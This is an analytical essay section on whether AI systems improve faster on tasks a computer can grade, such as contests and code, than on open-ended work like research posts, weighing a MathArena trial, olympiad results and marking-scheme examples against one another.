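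### Tasks with and without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. The gap between coding activity and releases is consistent with this argument.

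A plausible reason for such a gap is that when a computer can mark the answers, developers can let a model practise on huge numbers of problems and reinforce whatever works. This is harder to do for a business strategy or an essay. Contest answers are relatively easy to check by computer, more so in chess and programming than in olympiad proofs. If the gap is growing, a contest score overstates a system's progress on open-ended work by more each year.

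MathArena's trial of research posts fits this view, since the two agents that were strongest at mathematics, out of four, wrote posts poorly suited to their readers. Another agent, GLM-5.3, found a moderately interesting point but explained it very badly. However, the trial had only four posts and three reviewers, and no person attempted the same assignment. Many good mathematicians also write posts that only specialists can follow.

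The best argument against a sharp divide between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones is that the boundary keeps moving. On this view, open-ended tasks are often just tasks for which nobody has yet written down what good work looks like. In July 2025 Alexander Wei presented olympiad proofs as an example of work that is hard to check automatically, and so hard to train for. Within a year several systems had earned full marks. BrokenArXiv suggests that models can also learn when to admit defeat, which seems to be a matter of judgement but can be graded with a marking scheme. For code, engineers at Toptal turned a maintainer's objections into criteria that a computer could apply.

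It is also difficult to show that the gap is growing. That would require comparable scores on both kinds of task at two dates, and expert judges of open-ended work disagree so much that real improvement could go undetected.

But a marking scheme covers only what its author thought of, and someone has to choose the task before the scheme can be written. Toptal's engineers had already decided what the software needed, whereas the agents in the research-post trial had to decide for themselves what was worth writing about, and the best problem-solvers did poorly at this. There is some evidence of a gap today, but very little on whether it is widening.
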